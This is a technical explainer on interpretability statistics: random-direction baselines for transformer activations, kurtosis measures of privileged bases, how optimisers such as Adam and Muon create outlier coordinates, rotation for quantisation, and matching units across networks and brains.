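Researchers can correct for anisotropy by changing the activations or by changing how they draw the directions. Each correction also changes the null hypothesis.

| Correction | What it does | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising | Gives every unit the same variance before the rotation | Units resemble random directions once they all vary equally |
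| Whitening | Gives every direction the same variance and removes all correlations | The axes are arbitrary apart from variances and correlations |
| Removing dominant components | Deletes the few directions with the most variance | The axes are arbitrary in the rest of the space |
| Covariance-matched sampling | Favours directions along which activations vary more | The tested direction resembles others drawn with the same covariance |
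| Mixtures of real activations | Uses differences between the activations for random inputs | The tested direction resembles an arbitrary difference between inputs |

Standardising helps if a single unit has a much larger variance than the others. It does little if the dominant component is spread evenly over the units, because they already have similar variances. It has to come before the rotation, because rescaling the rotated axes afterwards doesn't change their correlations.

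Whitening removes the problem of near copies, since any two perpendicular directions are then uncorrelated. But it magnifies directions with very little variance, which may contain mostly noise. Each whitened coordinate is also a mixture of several units, so the test no longer applies exactly to the layer's native axes. Whitened data stay white under any rotation, so the mixture is not unique, and the natural choice is the version that stays closest to the native axes.

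Removing dominant components can discard the evidence a researcher is looking for. If a few units have extreme values because training privileged them, deleting those values means the test covers only the remaining axes. Any correction has to apply to both the native and the rotated activations.

To draw a covariance-matched direction, one multiplies a Gaussian vector by the square root of the activations' covariance matrix and divides the result by its length. Covariance-matched directions suit experiments that add a direction to an activation, because real activations differ mainly along high-variance directions. For experiments that only read activations, covariance matching makes the copying worse. In the 90% example, a typical covariance-matched direction has 80% of its squared length along the dominant component, which accounts for nearly all the variance along that direction. Researchers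 have used both isotropic and covariance-matched directions to build random dictionaries for comparison with SAEs.

### Random perturbations of GPT-2

Experiments on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, show how much the choice of baseline can matter. Researchers add a vector of a chosen length to the residual stream and measure how much the model's next-token predictions change. They usually measure this with the KL divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities stay the same and grows as they differ more from the original ones.

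In early 2024, such experiments showed that replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than moving the activation the same distance in an isotropic random direction. Lee and Heimersheim (2024) recount in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this result led researchers to call SAE errors pathological. It suggested that the errors lay in directions to which the model was unusually sensitive. But the random directions may instead have had unusually weak effects, because they lay mostly along directions in which real activations hardly vary.

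An earlier attempt at a better baseline used synthetic activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, moving the original activation towards one of them. Lee and Heimersheim pointed out that this also erases part of the original, because the direction of movement is the synthetic activation minus the original. They replaced it with two other baselines. The cov-random mixture is the difference between two synthetic activations, and the real mixture is the difference between two real activations, neither of which is the one under test.

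They tested these directions on the residual stream entering layer 6 of GPT-2 small, using about 2 million tokens of web text. They varied the length of the added vector from 0 to 101; the average distance between two real activations was about 82. Directions that erased part of the original activation had larger effects than the corresponding mixtures, which confirmed the flaw. Cov-random mixtures had larger effects than isotropic directions, so anisotropy mattered. Real and cov-random mixtures had similar effects, so in this experiment matching the covariance accounted for most of the extra disruption that real differences caused compared with isotropic noise.

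SAE errors no longer looked abnormal when compared with either mixture. Moving an activation the same distance along a mixture generally produced an average KL divergence close to that of the SAE reconstruction. The match was good at layer 6 but varied considerably between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. They also rely mainly on averages, and report that the pattern was less clear in individual cases.

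Isotropic directions also proved too weak a baseline for the directions that SAEs learn. At layer 6, the decoder directions of every SAE tested had a larger effect than isotropic directions. Compared with the new baseline, cov-random mixtures, the effect was larger for some SAEs and smaller for others, depending on the type of SAE and how many latents were active at a time.

SAE errors are systematic, not random noise. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its norm. On average, though, the errors seem to do about as much damage as ordinary differences of the same size between activations.

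Matching a few statistics of real activations does not reproduce all their properties. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) describes synthetic activations assembled from SAE latents with realistic statistics and geometry. These resembled real activations more closely than simpler mixtures of latents did. However, real activations are surrounded by a plateau, a range within which small disturbances hardly affect the model, and the synthetic ones lacked it.

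### Later baselines for language models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a statistic that depends less on how sensitive a model is to each direction. They measured how far they had to push an activation along each of two directions before the model's response crossed a threshold. Then they pushed along mixtures of the two and fitted an exponent p. If each direction is scaled by the push it needs alone, p = 2 means that an equal mixture needs the same size of push as either direction alone. If p is above 2, the mixture needs a larger push, which suggests that the two original directions are special to the model.

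In Gemma-2-9B, they compared three kinds of baseline with three kinds of candidate feature:

| Directions | Mean p |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random | 2.03 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Averages of differences between randomly paired activations | 2.05 |
| Averages of differences between prompts that differ in one concept | 2.42 |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 |
| Directions optimised to change later layers (MELBO) | 2.21 |

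The averages over random pairs are the most demanding baseline, because they are constructed like the concept directions and inherit the covariance of real activations. They still gave a value close to 2, the value for no effect, so anisotropy probably does not explain the higher values. The result for concept directions also held in five other models. The effect is modest, though. At p = 2.42, an equal mixture has to be only about 6% larger than a single direction to cross the threshold, and the 95% confidence interval for the MELBO directions began at only 2.01.

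*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) still uses isotropic directions as a control. It tests whether language models can report where in a text a concept vector was injected into their activations. The control injected isotropic directions of the same length, 200 for each of three random seeds. Qwen located these in 0.84% of cases, LLaMA in 6.71% and Gemma in 0%, all far less often than concept vectors, so length alone cannot explain how often the models locate concept vectors. However, the GPT-2 experiments suggest that an isotropic vector disturbs a model less than a realistic difference of equal length, so mixtures of real activations would provide a stricter test.

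A control can also resemble the tested direction too closely. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) examined a steering vector, which is a direction added to activations to change a model's behaviour. This one was meant to reduce Qwen3-14B's tendency to agree with users regardless of the truth, and was the average of the differences between paired examples. The paper compared it with 320 draws from each of three random families. The first family was isotropic, and the second lay within the eight largest principal components. The third used the same pairs as the original vector, but flipped the sign of each difference at random before averaging.

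They scaled the vectors so that each changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount. Scaling them to equal length would not have done this, since a model can be far more sensitive to some directions than to others.

| Random family | Standard deviation of the cosine with the steering vector | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws with a larger effect than the steering vector |
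|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Eight largest components | 0.338 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Random signs | 0.577 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

The steering vector's mean effect was 4.23. This was significant at the 0.01 level against the first two families but narrowly missed that threshold against random signs. All four random-sign draws with larger effects had cosines of at least 0.80 with the vector. A near copy of a direction has much the same effect as the original, so missing the threshold here is weak evidence that the vector lacks a specific effect. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting how closely the random directions align with the tested one. The isotropic family has the opposite limitation, because almost every draw is nearly perpendicular to the vector and few draws point along directions that the model uses.

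### Random weights that keep one trained property

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured what share of the variance in a layer's input a linear decoder can reconstruct from the layer's output. They compared trained weights with matched random controls in nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet and four trained on smaller image collections.

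Trained and random weights differ in many ways, so each control copies one trained property onto random weights. Two of the controls use the singular value decomposition, W = UΣVᵀ. U and V contain the singular vectors, which are directions in the layer's output and input. Σ contains the singular values, which are the factors by which W stretches the input directions. The spectrum-matched control keeps the trained singular values and draws the singular vectors at random, which is like applying one random rotation before the trained matrix and another after it.

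| Trained property copied onto random weights | Change in the mean share of variance recovered |
|---|---|
| Singular vectors | Rose in 11 of 13 models |
| Singular values | Fell in 13 of 13 |
| How often each channel is active | Fell in 13 of 13 |
| Scale and shift of batch normalisation | Fell in 9 of 10 |

These effects can cancel out. In ResNet50, trained weights recovered only 0.003 less of the variance than random ones. But copying the singular vectors raised the share recovered by 0.035, while copying the singular values and the activity rates lowered it by 0.021 and 0.022, respectively. Comparing the trained weights with a single unmatched baseline would not have shown these three effects. Some other effects are too small to interpret. Copying the singular values lowered the share by only 0.001 in MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0, and the researchers treat anything below about 0.01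 as within the uncertainty from their choice of decoder.

They also checked whether the overall size of the weights explained the effect of the singular values. Rescaling the spectrum-matched weights to the norm of the random ones changed the share by at most about 0.001 in the three networks tested, so the effect came from the relative sizes of the singular values. In VGG16, giving random weights the trained norm of each channel and the trained biases explained none of the gap between trained and random weights. Replacing the usual independent random weights with perpendicular ones changed the share by 0.004 to 0.014 in the ImageNet networks and never reversed the sign of a network's average gap.

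No property explained the gap in every network. Matching how often channels were active accounted for 87% of the squared gap in AlexNet, and the batch normalisation settings accounted for 87% in DenseNet121. Nothing Spiridonov and colleagues tried accounted for even half of it in VGG16, ResNet18, ResNet50 or GoogLeNet. Because they tried up to eight controls on each network, they regard a good match as consistent with an explanation but not as proof of one.

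## Measuring heavy tails across the coordinates of a transformer

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues studied why a few coordinates of a transformer are far larger than the rest. They used a score that depends only on how an activation vector's values are distributed across its coordinates. Unlike counting concept detectors, this doesn't require labelled images, and unlike removing units, it doesn't require a task on which to measure the damage.

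### Outliers in a space without special axes

Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other coordinate. Elhage and colleagues asked why these extreme values lie on single coordinates, rather than what the coordinates represent. By the symmetry argument, each coordinate of a 1,280-dimensional stream should hold only about 1/36 of a feature's size.

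They reproduced the outliers in a language model with 200 million parameters and a 1,280-dimensional stream. Following Dettmers, they first called any value above 6 or below −6 an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates crossed this threshold at least once over 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the number grew with depth. Other thresholds gave similar results, but they wanted a measure that didn't need a threshold.

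They chose kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For one token's activation vector, with n coordinates xᵢ and mean μ, it is

K = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / [(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − μ)²]².

Fourth powers give large values much more weight than squares do, so a few extreme coordinates raise the kurtosis, K, sharply. A Gaussian distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and many papers subtract 3 and report the excess kurtosis. Elhage and colleagues computed K for many tokens and took the mean.

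If the axes were arbitrary, the activations should have a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. Each feature would have a random direction, and the coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space are approximately independent Gaussian draws. An activation vector is a sum of such features, so its coordinates would also be approximately Gaussian. The measured kurtosis was far above 3, but it was almost exactly 3 after a fixed random rotation of the same activations.

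### What the rotated value can show

The rotated value would have been close to 3 whatever the network had learned. Rotating any fixed vector x with n coordinates uniformly at random preserves its length and makes its direction uniformly random, so we can write the result as |x|·g/|g|, where g contains n independent standard Gaussian numbers. Because the length of g is independent of its direction, the mean fourth power of each coordinate of g/|g| is the mean of gᵢ⁴ divided by the mean of |g|⁴, which is 3/(n(n + 2)).

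The uncentred kurtosis, which leaves out μ, equals n times the sum of the fourth powers, divided by the fourth power of the vector's length. Its expected value after the rotation is therefore

n · n · 3/(n(n + 2)) = 3n/(n + 2).

For n = 1,280, the expected kurtosis after a random rotation is 2.995. The derivation makes no assumption about x, so the same value applies to an untrained network. For a single vector, the rotated kurtosis varies around this mean with a standard deviation of about √(24/n), or 0.14. A rotated kurtosis near 3 confirms that the metric and the rotation work as intended. The evidence about the axes comes from the kurtosis in the native basis, which would also be close to 3 if that basis were a typical random one.

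One large coordinate is enough to move the native value far from 3. Suppose 1,279 coordinates are standard Gaussian numbers and the last one is 20, which is 20 times their standard deviation. The squares add up to about 1,279 + 400 = 1,679, and the fourth powers to about 3 × 1,279 + 160,000 = 163,837. The kurtosis is 1,280 × 163,837 / 1,679², or about 74. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes.

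| Size of the odd coordinate | Its share of the squared length | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 3.02 |
| 5 | 1.9% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 7% | 9.3 |
| 20 | 24% | 74 |
| 50 | 66% | 560 |

In the example with a value of 20, the vector has a cosine of 0.49 with the odd axis. The cosine between a random direction and a given axis has a standard deviation of 0.028, so chance cannot plausibly explain the alignment. One odd axis is therefore enough to reject the null hypothesis that the native basis is a typical random one, even though the other 1,279 axes are arbitrary by construction.

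A higher kurtosis does not mean that more axes are special. If all 1,280 coordinates followed a Laplace distribution, which has moderately heavy tails, every axis would be unusual but the kurtosis would be only about 6. If only k of a vector's n coordinates were nonzero, and those k were equal in size, the kurtosis would be n/k, so adding outliers can lower it.

### Tails across inputs

Researchers also compute kurtosis the other way round, for one coordinate over many inputs. A rotation affects this version differently. Suppose the n native coordinates are independent across inputs, with equal variances and excess kurtosis κ. A rotated coordinate is a weighted sum of them, with weights qⱼ whose squares add up to 1, and its excess kurtosis is κ Σ qⱼ⁴. From the derivation above, the expected value of Σ qⱼ⁴ is 3/(n + 2), so a rotation leaves an excess of about

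3κ/(n + 2).

With κ = 100 and n = 1,280, this is 0.23. Both versions of kurtosis end up near 3. Across coordinates, this holds for any vector, but across inputs it requires independent sources of equal variance.

Real activations can break those conditions, for example when a few tokens have extremely long vectors, as de Varda and colleagues found. Suppose all the vectors have Gaussian coordinates, but one in 100 is then multiplied by 100. The kurtosis across inputs is about 294 along every direction, so no rotation removes it and it isn't evidence about the axes. Kurtosis across coordinates is unaffected, because multiplying a whole vector by a constant doesn't change K.

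Kurtosis across coordinates and kurtosis across inputs can also give different results for an outlier coordinate. A coordinate that equals 20 for every token raises the kurtosis across coordinates to 74, but it has no tails across inputs because it never varies. Some real outliers are nearly constant. *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think* (2026) reports that deleting the dominant coordinate of a model with 1.3 billion parameters raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 15.66 to 448.70, while replacing it with its average over tokens raised perplexity only to 16.89. The model depends much more on the coordinate's usual value than on how it varies.

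### Why a value of 3 leaves the question open

Elhage and colleagues note that a kurtosis of 3 does not show that the axes are arbitrary. If each of the 1,280 coordinates carried exactly one feature, and the features had Gaussian activations of equal variance, the features would align perfectly with the axes but the kurtosis would still be 3. They consider this case unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse, which would produce heavy tails.

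The test can also miss sparse features. The table shows that a feature lying exactly along one axis, at three times the typical size, raises the kurtosis only to 3.02. If many features share each coordinate through superposition, their sum can look nearly Gaussian even when the axes affect some features differently from others. Averaging kurtosis across vectors can also hide departures from 3 in opposite directions. A vector whose coordinates are all 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 1, which is as incompatible with a random basis as a high value, but averaging it with the values for heavy-tailed vectors could give 3.

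The stream can also have a dominant direction when the kurtosis is near 3. For example, the kurtosis is 3 if a single direction makes up most of every activation vector but its weights on the coordinates are Gaussian. Kurtosis detects large components only if they concentrate on the axes.

### Excluding normalisation and number precision

The native values were far above 3, so something in the model or its training had to distinguish the axes. Elhage and colleagues first suspected LayerNorm, because its mean subtraction and separate gains depend on the basis. They trained a model with a form of RMSNorm with a single gain for the whole vector, which works the same way in every orthonormal basis. This model performed as well as the original, and its tails were, if anything, heavier.

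The other possible cause was finite precision. Computers store activations with 16 or 32 bits and lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a network might benefit from keeping large and small features on separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the residual stream of the trained RMSNorm model and adjusted the neighbouring matrices to match. If the model depended on its axes for accurate arithmetic, its predictions should have got worse. The loss was about 3.02 before the rotation, and on average it rose by much less than it differs between models trained from different random starting points.

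This test covers only the forward pass. Rounding could still matter during training, which also requires computing gradients.

### Training with built-in rotations

The researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, so that the stream's coordinates would differ from those in which the layers store their weights. Each model rotated the vectors its layers read from the stream and rotated their outputs back before writing them to it. Each rotation sits next to a trainable matrix that could absorb it, so the models can compute the same functions as an ordinary transformer.

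The first model used the same rotation everywhere, so all its layers worked in a common "computation basis" that differed from the stream's basis. The second used an independent rotation for every read and write, so the layers had no common basis. Both trained as well as the original after about a billion tokens.

| Model | Kurtosis in the stream's basis | Kurtosis just before the MLP |
|---|---|---|
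| Shared rotation | Almost exactly 3 | Similar to the original model |
| Independent rotations | Almost exactly 3 | Slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

In the model with a shared rotation, the heavy tails appeared in the basis of the weights but not in the stream's own coordinates, so the rounding of numbers stored in the stream cannot be their source. In the model with independent rotations, the heavy tails almost vanished. Elhage and colleagues infer that a single layer contributes little and that the outliers emerge when many layers reinforce the same coordinates. That model performed as well as the others, so a transformer doesn't need axis-aligned outliers to work.

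These results suggest that the optimiser may be the cause. Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient, m, and of its squared gradient, v. At each step it changes the weight by −ηm/(√v + ε), where η is the learning rate and ε is a small constant. Adam therefore scales the update to each weight separately, and this scaling depends on the basis in which the computer stores the weights.

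For example, suppose two weights have a gradient of (5, 0). On the first step, the ratio m/√v is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second, so Adam moves along (1, 0), up to sign. The rotation in the dog-and-cat example turns this gradient into (3, 4). Both ratios are now 1, so Adam moves along (1, 1). Plain gradient descent would move along (3, 4), the rotated version of its original step. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) traces the difference to the squaring of individual gradient entries, which does not commute with rotation. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, since squaring removes the signs.

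Singh demonstrated the effect inside attention heads. He trained two copies of a transformer that initially computed the same function but had differently rotated query and key weights, the matrices that determine which tokens attend to each other. With Adam, the copies diverged on the first step, and by the end of training the products of these matrices differed by 56%. With gradient descent, the copies stayed equivalent except for rounding error. Singh did not measure outliers in the residual stream, so the experiment shows that Adam depends on the basis but not that this dependence produces heavy tails.

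Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but did not conclusively identify it as the cause. By elimination, it was the strongest remaining candidate among the operations that depended on the basis, but another mechanism tied to the stored weights could have produced the same pattern. They had not yet trained a model with a different optimiser.

### Changing the optimiser

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a transformer with 12 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic children's stories. With Adam, its excess kurtosis rose above 100. They then trained the same model using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which steps along a running average of the gradients and does not depend on the basis. Excess kurtosis stayed near 0 throughout, although SGD needed about 16 times as many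 steps to reach the same loss.

The result is strong evidence that Adam was necessary for the outliers in this model, since the architecture and data stayed the same. They call it conclusive, but Adam and SGD differ in more than their dependence on the basis, and one small model does not show whether Adam is the only cause in larger ones.

A more selective change keeps Adam's scaling and alters only the basis in which it operates. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) did this with an optimiser called OrthoAdam, which multiplies each gradient by a fixed random rotation, calculates Adam's step from the result, and rotates the step back before changing the weights. The paper also tested two changes to the architecture. One was a single gain for the whole vector in place of one per coordinate, and the other was a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores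 into weights. Standard softmax weights always add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when nothing is relevant, and it usually attends to the first token. The modified version adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head attend to almost nothing.

The table shows their results for models with 130 million parameters. They trained the SGD models eight times as long as the others.

| Optimiser | Softmax | Normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
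|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Modified | Single gain | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum | Modified | Single gain | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | Modified | Single gain | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | Single gain | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Standard | Single gain | 323.0 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | RMSNorm, one gain per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |
| OrthoAdam | Modified | LayerNorm | 188.4 | 26.6 |

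With both architectural changes, rotating the basis of Adam's statistics lowered the kurtosis from 140 to 3 and barely affected perplexity. This is the most direct evidence that the coordinate-wise scaling matters. But when either change was missing, OrthoAdam did not prevent outliers. With one gain per coordinate in RMSNorm, it produced a higher kurtosis than the 230.4 that Adam produced in the same architecture. The lower rows of the table show that adaptive optimisers are not the only cause of the outliers, although Kaul and colleagues describe them as the primary one.

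The role of standard softmax is harder to explain, since softmax acts on token positions and doesn't single out any coordinate of the residual stream. In longer training runs with standard softmax, changing from Adam to OrthoAdam lowered the kurtosis of later tokens from 141.5 to 20.2, but that of the first token only from 514.9 to 446.4. The first token's outliers therefore seem to be partly a separate phenomenon.

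He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, also found that both the optimiser and the architecture contribute. Their kurtosis uses a different formula. They first take each coordinate's root mean square over all inputs, then divide the mean fourth power of these numbers by the square of their mean square. The result is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and n if one coordinate dominates completely. By the same kind of calculation as before, a random basis has an expected value of

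n/(n + 2) · (1 + 2t),

where t is the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the activations' uncentred covariance matrix, divided by the square of their sum. This runs from 1 for isotropic activations to almost 3 for activations along a single direction. A value of 3 is therefore not the right reference point for every paper that reports kurtosis.

They compared Adam with SOAP, an optimiser that runs Adam in a rotated basis learned separately for each weight matrix. In a 125-million-parameter model with LayerNorm, the kurtosis was 61.4 with Adam and 5.1 with SOAP. When they removed the normalisation layers and added other mechanisms to keep training stable, it was 12.0 with Adam and 1.2 with SOAP. Raising Adam's constant ε, which makes the scaling more uniform across weights, also reduced the outliers. They conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation layers and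 coordinate-wise scaling.

Muon, a newer optimiser, avoids coordinate-wise scaling. It decomposes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix as UΣVᵀ and uses UVᵀ, whose singular values are all equal, as the update. If the gradient rotates, U or V rotates with it, and so does the update. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) used Muon to train models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each.

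| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings too | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two architectural changes | 0.04 |

The two changes were a single gain in each normalisation layer and a trainable matrix between the embeddings and the rest of the network. The matrix separates the basis in which Adam updates the embeddings from the basis of the residual stream, much as Elhage and colleagues' built-in rotations separated the basis of the weights from that of the stream. With only one of the changes, excess kurtosis was still at least 66.69. Park and colleagues suggest that outliers arising in any part of the network spread to the rest.

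According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 all used Muon in pretraining, but the usual recipe keeps AdamW, a common variant of Adam, for the embeddings and scalar parameters. In Park and colleagues' experiment, a similar split removed only about 13% of the excess kurtosis. Current models trained with Muon may therefore still have a strongly privileged residual basis.

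Park and colleagues' final model still directed much of its attention to the first token, although it had no outliers. Standard softmax alone therefore doesn't make outliers inevitable, even though Kaul and colleagues could not remove them without modifying it. The two studies used different optimisers and treated the embeddings differently, and neither shows which difference explains the conflicting results.

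The timing of a change in optimizer also seems to matter. Caples and Neuhaus expected outliers to persist if training switched from Adam to SGD, because SGD has no mechanism that opposes features lying along axes. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) found that applying Muon to vision models already pretrained with AdamW did little to reduce their outliers.

### How a coordinate becomes an outlier

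If the architecture has no preferred coordinate, the outliers should fall on different ones when training starts from a different random seed. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos tested this in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), using three versions of the public language model Pythia-410m that differed only in their seeds. At the token that attracts the most surplus attention, the three largest coordinates were 357, 130 and 966 in one version, 110, 345 and 27 in another, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. In the run they followed in detail, the eventual top three were in place by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

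The residual basis is therefore privileged, in that training concentrates large values on a few of its axes. Chance early in the run determines which ones, so no particular axis is privileged in advance.

McClendon and colleagues also measured what keeps a large coordinate large. Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so the coordinate persists only if the gradient pushes the weights that write to it to grow at least as strongly. Before Adam's scaling, this push was about 0.0001 as a fraction of the weights' size, far below the decay coefficient of 0.01. After scaling, it exceeded the coefficient for the large coordinates but stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. Adam divides the gradient by √v, the square root of its average square, which is small for a small but persistent gradient, so the division amplifies it. This is the kind of mechanism that Elhage and colleagues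 lacked, but it does not explain why some large coordinates later collapse while others survive.

Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that a network could use outliers to control how strongly the rest of the vector affects the next layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by its length, so one very large coordinate makes all the others smaller after normalisation. In models that rely on this effect, the learned gains on the outlier coordinates were tiny (0.006 in one example, against an average of about 1), which suggests that these coordinates mainly serve to rescale the others.

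They tested the idea on models with 2 billion parameters. Limiting activations to 100 made training diverge, and limiting them to 1,000 raised the final loss slightly, from 1.964 to 1.970. In a model that already had a gate in its attention layers, they added a small learned gate that can rescale the vector directly after each normalisation layer. The largest activation fell from about 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell from 1.957 to 1.951.

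The need for rescaling can explain why a large component exists, but not why it lies on an axis, because RMSNorm divides by the vector's length and a large component in any direction would shrink the others equally well. Adam's scaling can explain the alignment, and so can RMSNorm's separate gain for each coordinate. A gain can suppress an outlier after normalisation without affecting other coordinates only if the outlier occupies a coordinate of its own. The models of Elhage and colleagues with independent rotations may have kept a large component along a direction that crosses many axes, which a kurtosis of 3 cannot rule out.

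### Rotating a model before compressing it

Engineers use the same rotations to make quantisation more accurate. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with few bits so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run, but outliers make it inaccurate. With 4 bits, a simple symmetric scheme has 15 levels, from −7 to 7 times a step size, and the largest absolute value in the vector sets the step. In the example with one coordinate of 20, the step is 20/7, or about 2.9. Every value between −1.4 and 1.4 then rounds to zero, including about 85% of the Gaussian coordinates. After a random rotation, the largest coordinate is typically about 4 and the step about 0.6, so about 20% of the coordinates round to zero.

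*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole language models, rotating the residual stream without changing the model's output and then quantising the model. It uses randomised Hadamard matrices, whose entries are all ±1/√n. These matrices are quick to apply and spread an outlier equally over all coordinates. With weights, activations and stored attention keys and values all quantised to 4 bits, the perplexity of LLaMA-2-70B rose by at most 0.47.

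*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) measured both effects of the rotation on Llama-3.2-3B. At the input to the attention layers, the rotation lowered the excess kurtosis from 24.41 to −0.02 and the 4-bit rounding error from 21.5% of the signal's power to 2.4%. At the input to the second matrix of the MLPs, the excess kurtosis fell from 222.17 to −0.06 and the error from 37.8% to 2.6%.

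Learned rotations can work better than random ones for quantisation. SpinQuant, a later method, learns its rotations. In Park and colleagues' 4-bit tests, the Adam-trained model had a perplexity of 14,475.51 with simple rounding, 16.62 with QuaRot's random rotations and 14.94 with SpinQuant. Their outlier-free model also improved, from 45.92 with simple rounding to 14.38 with QuaRot and 13.66 with SpinQuant.

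## Matching units to other models, brains and labelled features

Kurtosis can show that training treats some axes differently, but not what those axes respond to or whether a second network would develop similar ones. To find out, researchers compare each unit with something outside the network, such as a unit in another network, a small region of a human brain or a labelled property of the input. They then rotate the network's activations and repeat the comparison.

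### How the matching score works

The comparison needs two tables of responses to the same inputs. The source table, X, has one column for each unit of the network under test. The target table, Y, has one column for each unit, brain region or label. De Varda and colleagues calculate the score in four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into a training set and a test set.
2. For each column of Y, find the column of X with the largest absolute correlation on the training set.
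3. Measure the correlation of each pair on the test set, reversing its sign if it was negative in training.
4. Average these correlations over the columns of Y.

The test set is essential because a search through hundreds of columns will nearly always find a fairly high correlation by luck.

The dog-and-cat network shows how a rotation changes the score. Suppose a second network also has a dog unit and a cat unit, with the same responses to the three pictures. The table gives the correlation of each of these target units with the first network's axes, leaving out the test set for simplicity.

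| Target unit | Best native unit | First rotated axis | Second rotated axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Cat | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.28 |

The score is 1 in the native basis. After the rotation, both target units match the first rotated axis best, and the score falls to 0.86.

De Varda and colleagues use a third version of X as an upper reference, applying a rotation learned by gradient descent to maximise the score. They write the rotation as exp(S), the matrix exponential of a matrix S with Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a valid rotation, so the optimiser can change S freely. The search starts from the native basis, and they use a separate validation set to choose which rotation to keep. If the native axes matched the target's axes perfectly, no rotation could improve the score. The search may stop at a local optimum, so the best possible score could be somewhat higher than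 the one it finds.

The score lets several target units match the same source unit. Khosla and Williams show that this can mislead when networks differ in size. In their example, two three-unit networks have nothing in common, but each matches a six-unit network perfectly because the larger network contains counterparts of all their units. Their own score, soft matching, divides a fixed amount of weight per unit among its partners, and the larger network scores only 50% similarity with each smaller one. For networks of equal size, soft matching reduces to the best one-to-one pairing. The size bias matters less for a rotation test, since rotating a network does not change how many axes it has.

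The score can also miss privileged axes. Two networks could both have units that each represent a single feature, but if those features differ between the networks, their units would not match.

### Vision networks and sensory cortex

Khosla and Williams tested whether convolutional networks trained from different random weights develop similar units (the convergent basis hypothesis) or similar geometry with randomly rotated axes (the arbitrary basis hypothesis). They compared networks that differed in random seed, architecture (ResNet20 and VGG16) or training images (CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, two collections of small photographs). In each case, they rotated one network by fractional powers of a random rotation and measured the soft-matching score.

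The score fell steadily as the rotation increased. This held in both early and late layers when the networks differed only in seed, and across architectures and training sets. Units in these networks therefore resemble one another more than random axes do. Khosla and Williams describe the bases as similar but "obviously not identical".

They also compared four networks with fMRI recordings from four people who had each seen 1,000 photographs three times. fMRI measures blood flow in voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain a very large number of neurons. A linear regression on all of a network's units predicted the voxels about equally well for every network and visual area. Under soft matching, however, convolutional networks matched the ventral stream, the visual areas associated with recognising objects, better than vision transformers did. This comparison had no rotated baseline,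 so it can't show how much of the difference came from the axes. The transformers may have scored lower because their layer came from the residual stream, while the corresponding layer in a convolutional network follows a ReLU.

Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to hearing and to several kinds of brain data. They found consistent axes between individual people, between artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes have advantages, including fewer active neurons, less wiring to later areas and better generalisation under biologically realistic constraints. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

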